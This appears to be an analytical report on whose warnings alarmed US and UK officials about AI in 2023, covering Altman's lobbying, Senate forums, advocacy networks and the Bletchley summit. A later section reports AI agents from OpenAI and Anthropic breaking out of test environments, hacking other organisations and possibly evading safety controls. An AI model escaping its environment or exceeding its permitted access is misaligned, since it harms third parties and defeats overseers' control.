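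Altman's visits began before the network's best-known campaigns. In January he answered questions at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress and previewed GPT-4. On 4 May he went to the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House listed Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and science adviser among the officials present. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, also attended, and Biden's executive order later put her in charge of its reporting rules. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said his company and OpenAI had coordinated their messages beforehand.

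Altman returned for two days in May. On the 15th he spoke at a dinner that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Mike Johnson hosted for about 60 House members. The next day he testified at a three-hour Senate hearing, briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI's security risks and had dinner with more than a dozen senators.

It is harder to say how much Altman frightened officials. At the House dinner he had ChatGPT write a bill naming a post office after Lieu. One guest described the members as "riveted", according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station, and said that the demonstration caused "much amusement". When Altman had met Lieu in March, he had warned about jobs, saying that AI might cut the working week from five days to one. He was graver at the Senate hearing, where he said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". The Intelligence Committee may have heard something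 more alarming in private. But many of his hundred conversations were probably more about what ChatGPT could do than about catastrophe.

Altman won legislators' trust. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told The New York Times that other witnesses came with talking points, whereas Altman was "having a conversation". But Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, warned against being "too laudatory" of OpenAI. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, objected that Altman was "not only an expert, he's a stakeholder".

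Congress also sought to learn about AI from people outside the industry. Speaker Kevin McCarthy had already taken House members to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course (Goba, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress*).

### Who spoke at the Senate's AI forums

Between September and December 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed AI Insight Forums. In his opening remarks at the first, he said senators needed help from developers and from sceptics, including labour and civil rights groups. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that around 60 per cent of the 22 guests that day came from prominent technology companies. More than 65 senators attended but were not allowed to ask questions.

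More than 70 artists who use generative AI complained to Schumer about the guest list, writing that companies were dominating the conversation, according to Axios (2023). Schumer replied that his group was "balanced and diverse", and the later forums were more mixed. In the table, the figures for the first six forums are Miller's, and those for the last two come from sorting Miller's guest lists by employer. The business category includes investors and trade associations.

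| Forum | Guests | Business | Academics | Unions, think tanks, campaigners and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six together | 108 | 44 | 14 | 50 |
| Eighth, on risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Ninth, on national security | 21 | 11 | 0 | 10 |

The safety-advocacy network had only a few of these seats. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute spoke at the second forum. The eighth included Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, and an expert from CSET. CSET and CNAS had people at the ninth. Most of the guests in the right-hand column came to discuss other subjects, such as elections, jobs, privacy and discrimination.

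Few senators heard the eighth forum's discussion of catastrophe. Miller lists only two who attended any of the forum, apart from the four hosts. It took place on 6 December, five weeks after Biden signed his order, so it came too late to explain the alarm of that spring and summer.

Schumer opened the session by giving each guest 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Bourgon gave a double-digit percentage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, refused to give a number because the outcome depended on what people decided to do. He told Miller that the guests who put the risk at zero "coincided almost perfectly" with those with a financial interest in AI.

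Russell had signed the pause letter, so he was not a neutral observer. But if he was right, many of the business guests at the forum were reassuring senators, and it would be a mistake to count every company seat as a source of alarm, just as it would be to count every dollar of company lobbying as one.

The first forum probably had more influence, because two-thirds of the Senate attended. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" and said afterwards that she had "learned a lot". Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Senators may have left more convinced they had to act, but Lummis did not say she had become more afraid.

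### What officials said had worried them

Several officials explained in public why AI concerned them. The table sorts their explanations by the kind of source they named.

| Official | Date | What the official named | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu | January 2023 | A paragraph by ChatGPT, a car crash, errors in facial recognition | Own use of a chatbot; harm from existing AI |
| Richard Blumenthal | May 2023 | A clone of his own voice, Altman's use of the word "scary", Congress's failure on social media | Own use of AI; company head; earlier policy failure |
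| Josh Hawley | May 2023 | A conversation with a psychiatry researcher | Scientist from another field |
| Chuck Schumer | June 2023 | Unnamed experts | Unclear |
| Richard Blumenthal | July 2023 | Constituents' fears, testimony from Amodei and two professors | Voters; company head; scientists |
| Joe Biden, as described by an aide | October 2023 | Fake images, voice cloning, a film | Seeing AI's output; fiction |

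Mike Rounds, Schumer's Republican partner, is not included here because his reported remarks on the forums were about what to do next. FedScoop reported that after the second forum he wanted a federal equivalent of the American Society for Testing and Materials, which writes technical standards.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave the fullest account of the president's thinking. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes him as saying that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He worried that scammers would call older people in the voice of someone they loved. He also believed that government had acted too late on social media, and told his staff that they could not "move at a normal government pace" on AI.

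Biden heard from many people while the order was taking shape. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings. Some of the scientists he met gave him reasons for hope by showing how AI could model floods or help explain the origins of the universe. Labour and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, also pressed the White House to deal with AI's existing harms.

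Most of the dangers that Reed described were fraud and deception rather than engineered pandemics or loss of control. The exception came from the latest *Mission: Impossible*, which Biden watched and in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that the president "saw plenty more to worry about". But Biden was already alarmed before he saw the film, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, and the order was months in the making. The film opened on 12 July, more than two months after Biden had spoken of "enormous danger" to the chief executives.

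The date of Lieu's concern is the easiest to establish. Lieu (2023) opened *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* with a paragraph by ChatGPT about autonomous weapons and devastating cyberattacks, and wrote that it reflected his own views. His less dramatic examples included a pile-up in a San Francisco tunnel, which he linked to Tesla's driving software, and facial recognition that works less well on darker skin. Three days later he introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written, according to *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2023).

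Lieu did not attribute his concern to any developer or safety group. He wrote that he and his staff had spent more than two years working with privacy and technology experts on a facial recognition bill. Outside specialists had therefore influenced his work on AI, but on a subject the safety-advocacy network seldom stresses.

Hawley said at the May hearing that a psychiatry researcher had told him the night before that generative AI might matter far more than the internet. He wondered whether it would be like the printing press or the atom bomb. His specific worries were more conventional. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) emphasised elections and company liability. After the July hearing, his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed supply chains, jobs moving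 abroad and the power of big technology companies over smaller AI firms.

### Blumenthal in May and July

Blumenthal is the most useful case because he opened two hearings on the same subject ten weeks apart. He began the May hearing by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and other software had read in an imitation of his voice. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he says his "biggest nightmare" may be the loss of huge numbers of jobs. He also mentions disinformation, fraud and housing discrimination, but his opening statement does not mention human extinction.

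By 25 July, Blumenthal was speaking of machines that copy themselves, "pandemic grade viruses" and "potentially even human extinction" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). Several witnesses had told him that the worst biological dangers might be two years away. In May he had wanted Congress to act before the threats became real, but in July he said that the future was "here and now".

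This is one of the clearest signs of growing urgency in any senator's public statements that year, and Blumenthal said where some of it came from. People in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was "scary", and the "science fiction image" of a machine out of control held their attention. The witnesses' written testimony then "reinforced" these nightmares. Like Romney two months later, he was describing a fear that already existed, though the two-year estimate seems to have been new to him.

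The witnesses were Amodei, Russell and Yoshua Bengio. If the two professors count as independent scientists, a developer and the scientific community alarmed Blumenthal together. But both professors had signed the pause letter, so someone who credits the advocacy networks could count them as part of the network. Even then, developers helped alarm him, because Amodei was on the same panel.

The extinction statement had also appeared between the two hearings, and Blumenthal noted that many other experts had mentioned an existential threat. He still worried about more familiar problems, and his office put his question about "immediate threats" to elections first in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*.

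The network had also reached the subcommittee in writing. Blumenthal entered a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute in the record of the May hearing, where it fills three pages. A report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another advocacy group, fills more than 1,200 pages. He probably read neither in full, and he did not say that either had changed his mind.

### Why officials' explanations are partial evidence

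Officials give such explanations for a purpose. Reed was speaking to reporters on the eve of the signing, and a story about the president's dog is easier for the public to follow than computing thresholds. A senator gains more by saying that voters are frightened than by crediting a lobbyist, a donor or a fellow. Schumer's "experts" could have been company scientists, professors or RAND staff.

People also tend to remember a cloned voice or a film better than a memo, even if the memo did more to change their views. They may not know who arranged the experience. Reed did not say who showed Biden the fake images. If an adviser chose them to worry him, the adviser deserves some of the credit Reed gave to the technology.

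These weaknesses affect the two sides unequally, and officials' explanations will tend to understate the network's influence. A chief executive who testifies on television is hard to forget, whereas a fellow's work reaches a senator through senior aides, often without the fellow's name on it. Officials' silence about fellows therefore does not prove that the fellows had no effect, but it is not evidence for the strong version either.

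Lieu's article is better evidence than most of the others. He wrote it in his own words, apart from the paragraph he credited to ChatGPT, and published it before either side's main campaign. It shows that at least one technically trained legislator could become worried without a prominent warning from the companies or the network. Few of his colleagues had his training, and he wrote that only three members of Congress had a computer science degree.

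### Scientists, China and voters

ChatGPT and GPT-4 made later warnings easier to believe. Hawley said in May 2023 that Congress could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The safety-advocacy network had been warning of catastrophe for years without much response from Washington. OpenAI built both systems, so in one sense a developer did cause the alarm. But releasing a product is different from briefing officials about its dangers, and ChatGPT would have impressed legislators even if Altman had never gone to Washington to brief them.

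Famous scientists also influenced officials. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023, three days before the White House meeting. Hinton and Bengio had helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, and neither was selling a model, which made them persuasive to people who distrusted both companies and campaigners. Blumenthal introduced Bengio in July as one of the "fathers of A.I."

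The independence of scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton makes it harder to estimate how much of officials' alarm came from the advocacy network. Advocacy groups asked these scientists to sign statements and publicised their warnings, which may have made them more influential. But the scientists could also have warned officials without help. Hinton, for example, did not need the Center for AI Safety to attract attention when he left Google.

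Competition with China also made AI urgent for some officials. Schumer said in October that if Congress did not act, "China will get ahead of us". Miller counted eight references to China in Schumer's opening remarks at the forum on national security, which ran to about 450 words. This concern can lead an official to want faster development and more military spending. It differs from concern about a severe risk from AI itself, although both put AI on the agenda.

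Voters were worried as well. In November Schumer quoted a poll in which nearly six in ten American adults expected AI tools to spread more false information in the 2024 elections. That finding would give a senator reason to work on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, but it is weak evidence of worry about catastrophe. Blumenthal's constituents talked about machines out of control, which is closer to the alarm that both explanations are meant to account for. No one has established whether they got the idea from advocates, executives or films.

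### The channels of company influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best study of how companies influence American AI policy. It is based on 17 interviews with specialists in January and February of that year. Most of the interviewees came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. The researchers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones AI companies were using.

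In 15 of the interviews, specialists mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some problems and away from others. They mentioned direct advocacy, such as dinners and private meetings, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in nine. In seven, they mentioned status, including technical prestige and the wish of some elected officials to be close to a "cool tech CEO". What Altman did in Washington in the spring fits several of these descriptions.

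The study supports the view that developers could shape what officials worried about, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that developers made officials afraid. Most interviewees thought company influence would lead to weak rules or none, and few worried that companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Interviewees described executives telling officials that people who really understood AI were not frightened of it, and said companies regularly used an "arms race" with China as an argument against regulation.

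Wei and colleagues asked only about companies, so comparing companies' influence with the network's would require a similar study of advocacy groups. They did not choose interviewees at random, and they excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei was a fellow at RAND, whose part in the executive order had become controversial by then. The interviewees may still be right about companies despite these limitations.

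Altman's message changed after 2023. When he next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that regulation should not slow American AI down, and the hearing was mainly about beating China, according to Fortune (2025). Senators were friendly to him both when he warned them and when he reassured them, so his access to them is a poor guide to how alarmed they became.

Companies still have that access. In May 2026 an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other firms. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip* that Lieu's legislative director was among the aides. The companies wanted industry-friendly federal rules that would override state laws, and had little reason to alarm the aides about AI.

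### Escaped AI agents and the alarm of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's reportedly breached three firms. Officials had previously reacted only to forecasts, and now they also had a serious incident to react to.

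House Democrats responded within weeks. On 10 August they sent a letter with 29 signatures to OpenAI and another with 22 to Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They asked how the agents had escaped, how the companies had monitored them and whether the models had evaded safety controls. They also called for hearings. Reuters had reported that monitoring was switched off during some earlier OpenAI tests, and legislators repeatedly raised this.

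Hawley opened a Senate investigation a month later. Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, report that he sent Altman 16 questions and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless". He cited OpenAI's own account of the breach as his reason for the inquiry, but he also wrote that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. In 2023 his office had emphasised elections, liability and jobs, so his stated concerns had moved much closer to the network's.

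Hawley's letter makes it hard to say that events now matter more than the people warning about AI. He had a specific breach to investigate, and the researchers gave him a reason to see it as part of a larger danger. The wider alarm in Congress followed the researchers' warnings, but those warnings might have attracted much less attention if no agent had escaped.

The companies also controlled much of what officials knew about the events, since they decided what to disclose about incidents in their own test environments and how to describe them. OpenAI investigated itself and published a report, but Hawley complained that it had "redacted many important details". METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations, also examined the breach, but their investigation was incomplete and limited in scope.

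Neither the breach nor the warnings persuaded the White House to slow AI development. Altman and Amodei issued loud public warnings in mid-September, and President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. President Biden had already been uneasy about AI when both men met him in 2023. Trump, by contrast, was worried about losing ground to China and about the stock market, and members of his administration attacked effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini observed that public hostility to AI seemed to grow after those attacks began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

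## Britain in 2023: advisers, secondments and company heads at the same time

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government regarded existential risk from AI as improbable. By November it was hosting an international summit on the most dangerous AI systems. Between those months, campaigners, think tanks and company heads all reached the government within weeks of one another, and some of the people it appointed had ties to all of them. This makes it harder to credit one side in Britain than in Washington.

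In September 2023 Politico published the best-known investigation, Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, which attributed the British government's alarm about AI both to advisers sympathetic to effective altruism and to Sunak's close contact with the heads of AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites Clarke in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, where it argues that concern about existential risk often drew attention away from the harms that companies were already causing.

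The dates in the table come from government publications, Politico and a history that Ritchie and colleagues wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). This think tank belongs to the safety-advocacy network and took part in some of the events, so Ritchie and colleagues are well informed but not neutral.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| March | The government publishes its white paper on AI | Neither: this is the starting point |
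| 13 April | Ian Hogarth's article appears in the Financial Times | The network, with reservations |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The companies |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | Both |
| June | Sunak announces the summit | Unclear, because accounts of its origin conflict |
| June | Hogarth becomes chair of the government's AI taskforce | The network, but too late to explain Sunak's first alarm |
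| July | Think tanks and company staff publish a joint paper on regulating "frontier AI" | Both |
| Summer | The Centre for Long-Term Resilience presents that paper at 10 Downing Street | The network, with a paper that company staff helped to write |
| September | The taskforce announces partners, most of them with effective altruist donors | The network |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park | Neither clearly |

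### From the white paper to Hogarth's article

The UK government mentioned existential risk in one sentence of its white paper, in a box about a proposed central team to monitor risks. It gave two examples, AI biosecurity and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the same box it wrote that its approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk".

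Officials and legislators had heard such warnings before. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that AI's real risks were "far more mundane". The government's 2021 AI strategy proposed future work on catastrophic dangers, but only in a section at the end. By early 2023, the network had not made the subject urgent in London.

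The pause letter soon reached Parliament, where the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in a Commons debate on 17 April and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, later dated Sunak's alarm to the letter. Before it, he said, everyone in Britain "was asleep at the wheel", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). If he is right, the network had a large effect. But Tudorache was watching from Brussels and had his own stricter law to defend, and Sunak promised to look "very carefully" at the danger two months after the letter, in response to the extinction statement.

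Hogarth's article appeared in the middle of those two months. He was a technology investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014, including Anthropic, and had signed the pause letter. *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) describes a dinner that February at the London home of an AI researcher. Hogarth asked another guest, who had made important contributions to the industry, how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the guest replied. Hogarth wrote that his concerns of some years then turned into "deep fear". He objected that a few private companies were making, without democratic oversight, decisions that could affect all life on Earth. He believed that many of the people leading the race would sincerely welcome governments stepping in.

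Hogarth was about to take a senior government post, so this is an unusually direct account of how someone in that position became alarmed. He attributed his fear to a conversation with people who worked on AI, not to a think tank or a campaign. That is some evidence for the influence of the industry's researchers, though he was hearing from a worried scientist over dinner, not being briefed by a company. The article also helped the network's cause. Clarke reported that effective altruists credited it with bringing their arguments to a mainstream audience, and that it helped fuel the news coverage to which Sunak eventually responded. Nobody has reported whether Sunak read it before he met the company heads.

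### The meeting on 24 May

Sunak and his science secretary, Chloe Smith, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei at 10 Downing Street. In a joint statement that day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". A white paper published less than two months earlier had given existential threats one sentence.

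The joint statement doesn't show who raised existential threats. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest later account. In it, after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying that he wanted to talk about the risks. If that account is right, someone or something had already worried him before he met the chief executives that day.

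Part of that account doesn't fit the dates. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak asked why the executives had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That describes the extinction statement, which came out six days after the meeting. He cannot have meant the pause letter, because none of the three had signed it. Sunak may have seen the extinction statement before its release, or the two people, speaking more than a year later, may have mixed up separate conversations. Either way, they remembered him as troubled that company heads had signed it, and the executives could have alarmed him by signing even if they said nothing alarming at the meeting.

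Accounts also differ about the summit. Ritchie and colleagues, relying on later reporting by Politico, write that the three executives argued Britain could lead an international summit. TIME reports that Sunak invited them to a summit his government was already planning. Both could be true if the executives were encouraging an idea officials already had. In 2018, the Lords committee had suggested a global summit in London, although on the ethical use of AI.

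On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of "the most extreme risks of all". The pioneers who had issued such warnings by then included the three company heads as well as Hinton and Bengio. Sunak did not credit any think tank or campaign group.

In the same speech he announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. TIME reports that the government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let anyone who had them run the model. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request when they found they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and some privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

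Those negotiations suggest that the government was not simply carrying out the companies' wishes, since it asked for something they were determined to keep. Officials also learned how much they depended on the companies' goodwill. That dependence concerns the companies' power over policy, but it doesn't explain Sunak's worry, which came earlier.

### Hogarth and Clifford in government

The government had set up its Foundation Model Taskforce in April with £100 million. At first the aim was mainly economic, to build British AI capability and encourage adoption, though ministers also spoke of safety. In June Sunak appointed Hogarth to lead it and moved its focus towards safety, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

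Hogarth was appointed after the Downing Street meeting, so nothing he did as chair can explain why Sunak was worried in May, although the appointment is often treated as a sign of the network's power. A prime minister who was already anxious about AI would naturally choose a chair who shared his anxiety, just as a worried senator might take on an AI fellow. Hogarth could still have spread the concern to other officials and sustained it until November.

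The taskforce gave the network much closer access to government than the American fellowships did. In September it announced four partner organisations, and Clarke found that effective altruist donors had funded three of them. One was the Center for AI Safety, and another was ARC Evals, which tested whether advanced models could cause catastrophes. ARC Evals' parent organisation had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $3.25 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up. The third started with a grant from the charitable arm of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange.

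David Krueger, a Cambridge professor with a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, was one of two researchers joining the taskforce. A civil servant who supported its work also helped to teach an introductory course on AI safety for policy professionals. But the taskforce also took advice from national security officials, whose interest in cyberattacks and biological weapons doesn't depend on effective altruism. Hogarth said those two dangers weighed heavily on him. When the government removed "safety" from the name of the taskforce's successor in February 2025, Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). His remark suited a government that was changing its emphasis, but it was consistent with what he had said in 2023.

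Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of Krueger's doctoral students, had been advising the science department on AI since April, before Sunak met the executives, so he is more likely than Hogarth to have been an early influence from inside government. Clarke did not report what Rajkumar told ministers, or whether any of it reached Sunak.

Matt Clifford, an investor in technology start-ups, had links to both sides. He chaired the government's research funding agency ARIA, advised the taskforce and represented Sunak in preparing the summit. TIME reported in a 2024 profile that he was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies and had helped design the taskforce in spring 2023. Clifford told the magazine that governments had protocols for talking to one another but, until that year, had none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought he could provide that connection.

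Clifford made a similar offer to effective altruists at one of their conferences in London in June 2023. He urged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or go there on secondment, because most people in policy were "not familiar" with arguments that his audience knew well. He also warned them that hyping an apocalypse was usually a poor way to persuade policymakers. A government spokesperson told Politico that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement".

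Clarke used the speech to show that Clifford sympathised with the movement. The speech is also evidence that the network had not yet persuaded many officials. Clifford, who was well placed to know, still thought most people in policy had never heard the network's arguments, weeks after Sunak had raised the risks with the chief executives.

The Citizens, a campaign group, examined the taskforce in October 2023 and blamed "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". It noted that two co-founders of DeepMind, including Hassabis, had invested in Clifford's company. The group was hostile to both influences and offered no evidence that Clifford's advice favoured his investors. But it is understandable that the group found it hard to blame only one influence, since any warning Clifford passed on in the spring of 2023 could have come from a chief executive, a safety researcher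 or both.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is the best-documented case of a British think tank taking the network's concerns to the centre of government. Former civil servants set it up in 2020, and Tallinn's fund was its main donor. CLTR sent its response to the white paper to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AI policy. In that response, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), CLTR praised much of the government's approach and noted that concern about "societal-scale risks from AI" had grown since March.

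In an August update that Politico obtained, CLTR reported that its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was arranging a secondment to DSIT for one day a week until the summit. In the meantime she was informally advising several of the department's policy teams. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Clarke that there had "definitely been a push" to move people from existential risk organisations into policymaking. He had reservations, because he thought researchers so deeply connected to the bodies they wanted to regulate could not claim to be objective. Whittlestone replied that she too worried about companies dominating the discussion and had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit.

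The one-day secondment began after the summit had been announced, so it cannot have caused the original alarm, but it could have affected what the summit covered. The same is true of the paper that CLTR presented at 10 Downing Street. CLTR published it in July with GovAI, several academics, and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper was about "frontier AI", meaning highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and explored licensing. Sunak's special advisers on AI and DSIT's director and deputy director attended the presentation.

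The network evidently had access to the prime minister's advisers. But it used that access to present a paper that company staff had helped write, so someone who believes the companies alarmed the government could cite the same meeting as evidence. Nobody has published a record of how the advisers reacted.

The word "frontier" spread quickly. Four leading developers founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, the government used the word in the taskforce's new name, and in September it announced that the summit would concentrate on frontier AI. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, saw the term as a way to ensure that large companies were included, since only they were building such models. CLTR and its co-authors may have helped supply the government's vocabulary and the scope of its summit, but the government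 did not adopt the licensing they had explored.

### Replies from the government and the network

The government denied that effective altruism was influencing its policy. A spokesperson said that the taskforce was meant to secure AI's benefits as well as manage its risks, and that ministers had consulted widely on the white paper. The partners' funding and the advisers' backgrounds show that the movement's supporters had access, but they don't refute the denial, because ministers can listen to people from a movement without adopting its priorities.

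Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy answered the charge that effective altruists were serving AI companies. He said that people inspired by the movement had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees were supporting strong regulation over industry objections.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said that existential risk think tanks had been petitioning the government for years about pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Ministers had become more receptive, but "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it," he said. "I just think the world's gotten worse."

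Belfield's argument is strong on timing. If the network had made much the same case since well before 2023, its lobbying alone cannot explain why ministers changed their minds that spring. The Lords committee's reaction in 2018 supports him, and so does the government's explanation. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and did not attribute the surprise to campaigners or company briefings.

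But earlier lobbying can matter when circumstances change. Like RAND in Washington, the British think tanks had arguments, papers and staff ready, and they may have influenced which dangers officials worried about once they were alarmed. Belfield may also have understated how much the network had grown, since CLTR was only three years old and the push Kemp described was putting more of the network's people near ministers.

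### Why the summit was about existential risk

The summit's subject may also make Sunak seem more alarmed than he was. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters that the prime minister had chosen existential risk so that the summit would not duplicate work being done elsewhere, such as in the Group of Seven. White worked for the government, and his explanation describes a diplomatic choice more than a fear. ITPro Today also cites researchers and civil society leaders who thought Sunak was courting technology companies while the British economy was weak. Hassabis welcomed the summit's focus, saying that people should not wait until "the eve of AGI" to discuss its risks.

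Such motives are compatible with real concern. Sunak could have believed that AI was dangerous and also seen that a summit on it would give Britain a role that Washington and Brussels had not taken. But they make the summit weaker evidence of his alarm than the question he reportedly asked the executives in May.

In an early draft of the summit's declaration, dated 16 October, British officials warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" and of AI systems that might try to increase their own influence and reduce human control (Milligan and Deutsch 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*). Britain was therefore pressing other governments to share its view of the danger. By that date the taskforce, DSIT, CLTR and the companies had all been discussing frontier AI for months, so the phrase cannot be traced to any one of them.

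*Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an assessment by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, lists an agreement on testing models and a permanent AI Safety Institute among the summit's concrete results. But Perrigo (2023) observed at the time, in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, that there were few details about the promised access to models. The companies had accepted government testing in principle but kept much of the control over how it would work.

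### Later recollections and meeting records

People involved have since said more about why the government acted than about who persuaded it. In 2026 Sunak defended the institute he had created by repeating that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is a reason to distrust developers' assurances, but it doesn't show whose warning he believed.

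In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, two of the institute's leaders, looked back on the worries of late 2023. They recalled the summit's declaration, a forecast by Britain's cyber agency that AI would make attacks worse, and Hassabis's call for governments to take AI's risks seriously. Their mention of Hassabis is modest evidence that the companies influenced officials. But they were marking an anniversary, and citing a famous name is more useful for that than citing a think tank's memo.

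British departments publish quarterly lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words about the purpose. These lists are a more systematic source, and a count like lgonza's, but for the spring of 2023, would show which organisations met ministers. It would probably make the network look weaker than it was. The company heads were photographed with the prime minister, while CLTR presented to special advisers and civil servants, and the lists generally leave out their meetings with think tanks.

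The most important period is the six weeks between Hogarth's article on 13 April and the Downing Street meeting with executives on 24 May. If TIME's account is right, Sunak was already worried before that meeting began. During those weeks Hinton left Google, Rajkumar was already advising DSIT and Clifford was helping to design the taskforce. A list of ministers' meetings would not show what any of these three men, or the newspapers, had led Sunak to think.

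## Whether the network is independent of the companies

Company staff helped write the paper that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience took to Downing Street. RAND's president joined a trust that oversees Anthropic weeks before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped draft. Ties like these could undermine the rival explanation, because a network that only passed on the companies' message would not be a separate influence.

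### Three possible relations

Critics such as Tim Stretton describe the network as a channel for the companies. If they are right, the companies should be funding or directing the network, its proposals should help their business, and its positions should change when theirs do.

Another possibility is that the network and the companies have a common origin. A small community of researchers and donors was worrying about AI before the companies were worth much. Some of its members later founded AI developers, while others went into grant-making or policy. If so, one would expect the two groups to have old friendships, shared donors and similar warnings, and to start disagreeing once the developers had products to sell.

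The network could also be independent of the companies and sometimes oppose them. If so, we would expect its groups to campaign for rules that developers resist, and to criticise a developer even when their own donors have invested in it.

The relationship between the network and the companies may vary by year and by group, because people with a common origin can later work for one another or fall out. Their relationship in 2023 matters most for explaining that year's alarm, and a quarrel in 2026 is only indirect evidence of what it was then.

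### Money, board seats and family

Open Philanthropy's closest ties were to OpenAI and Anthropic. The table's sources are *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an Open Philanthropy grant page (2017) and Fortune (2025).

| Date | Tie |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Sam Altman leads a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million over three years; its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joins OpenAI's board and stays until 2021 |
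| 2021 | Moskovitz invests in Anthropic as part of a $124 million funding round |
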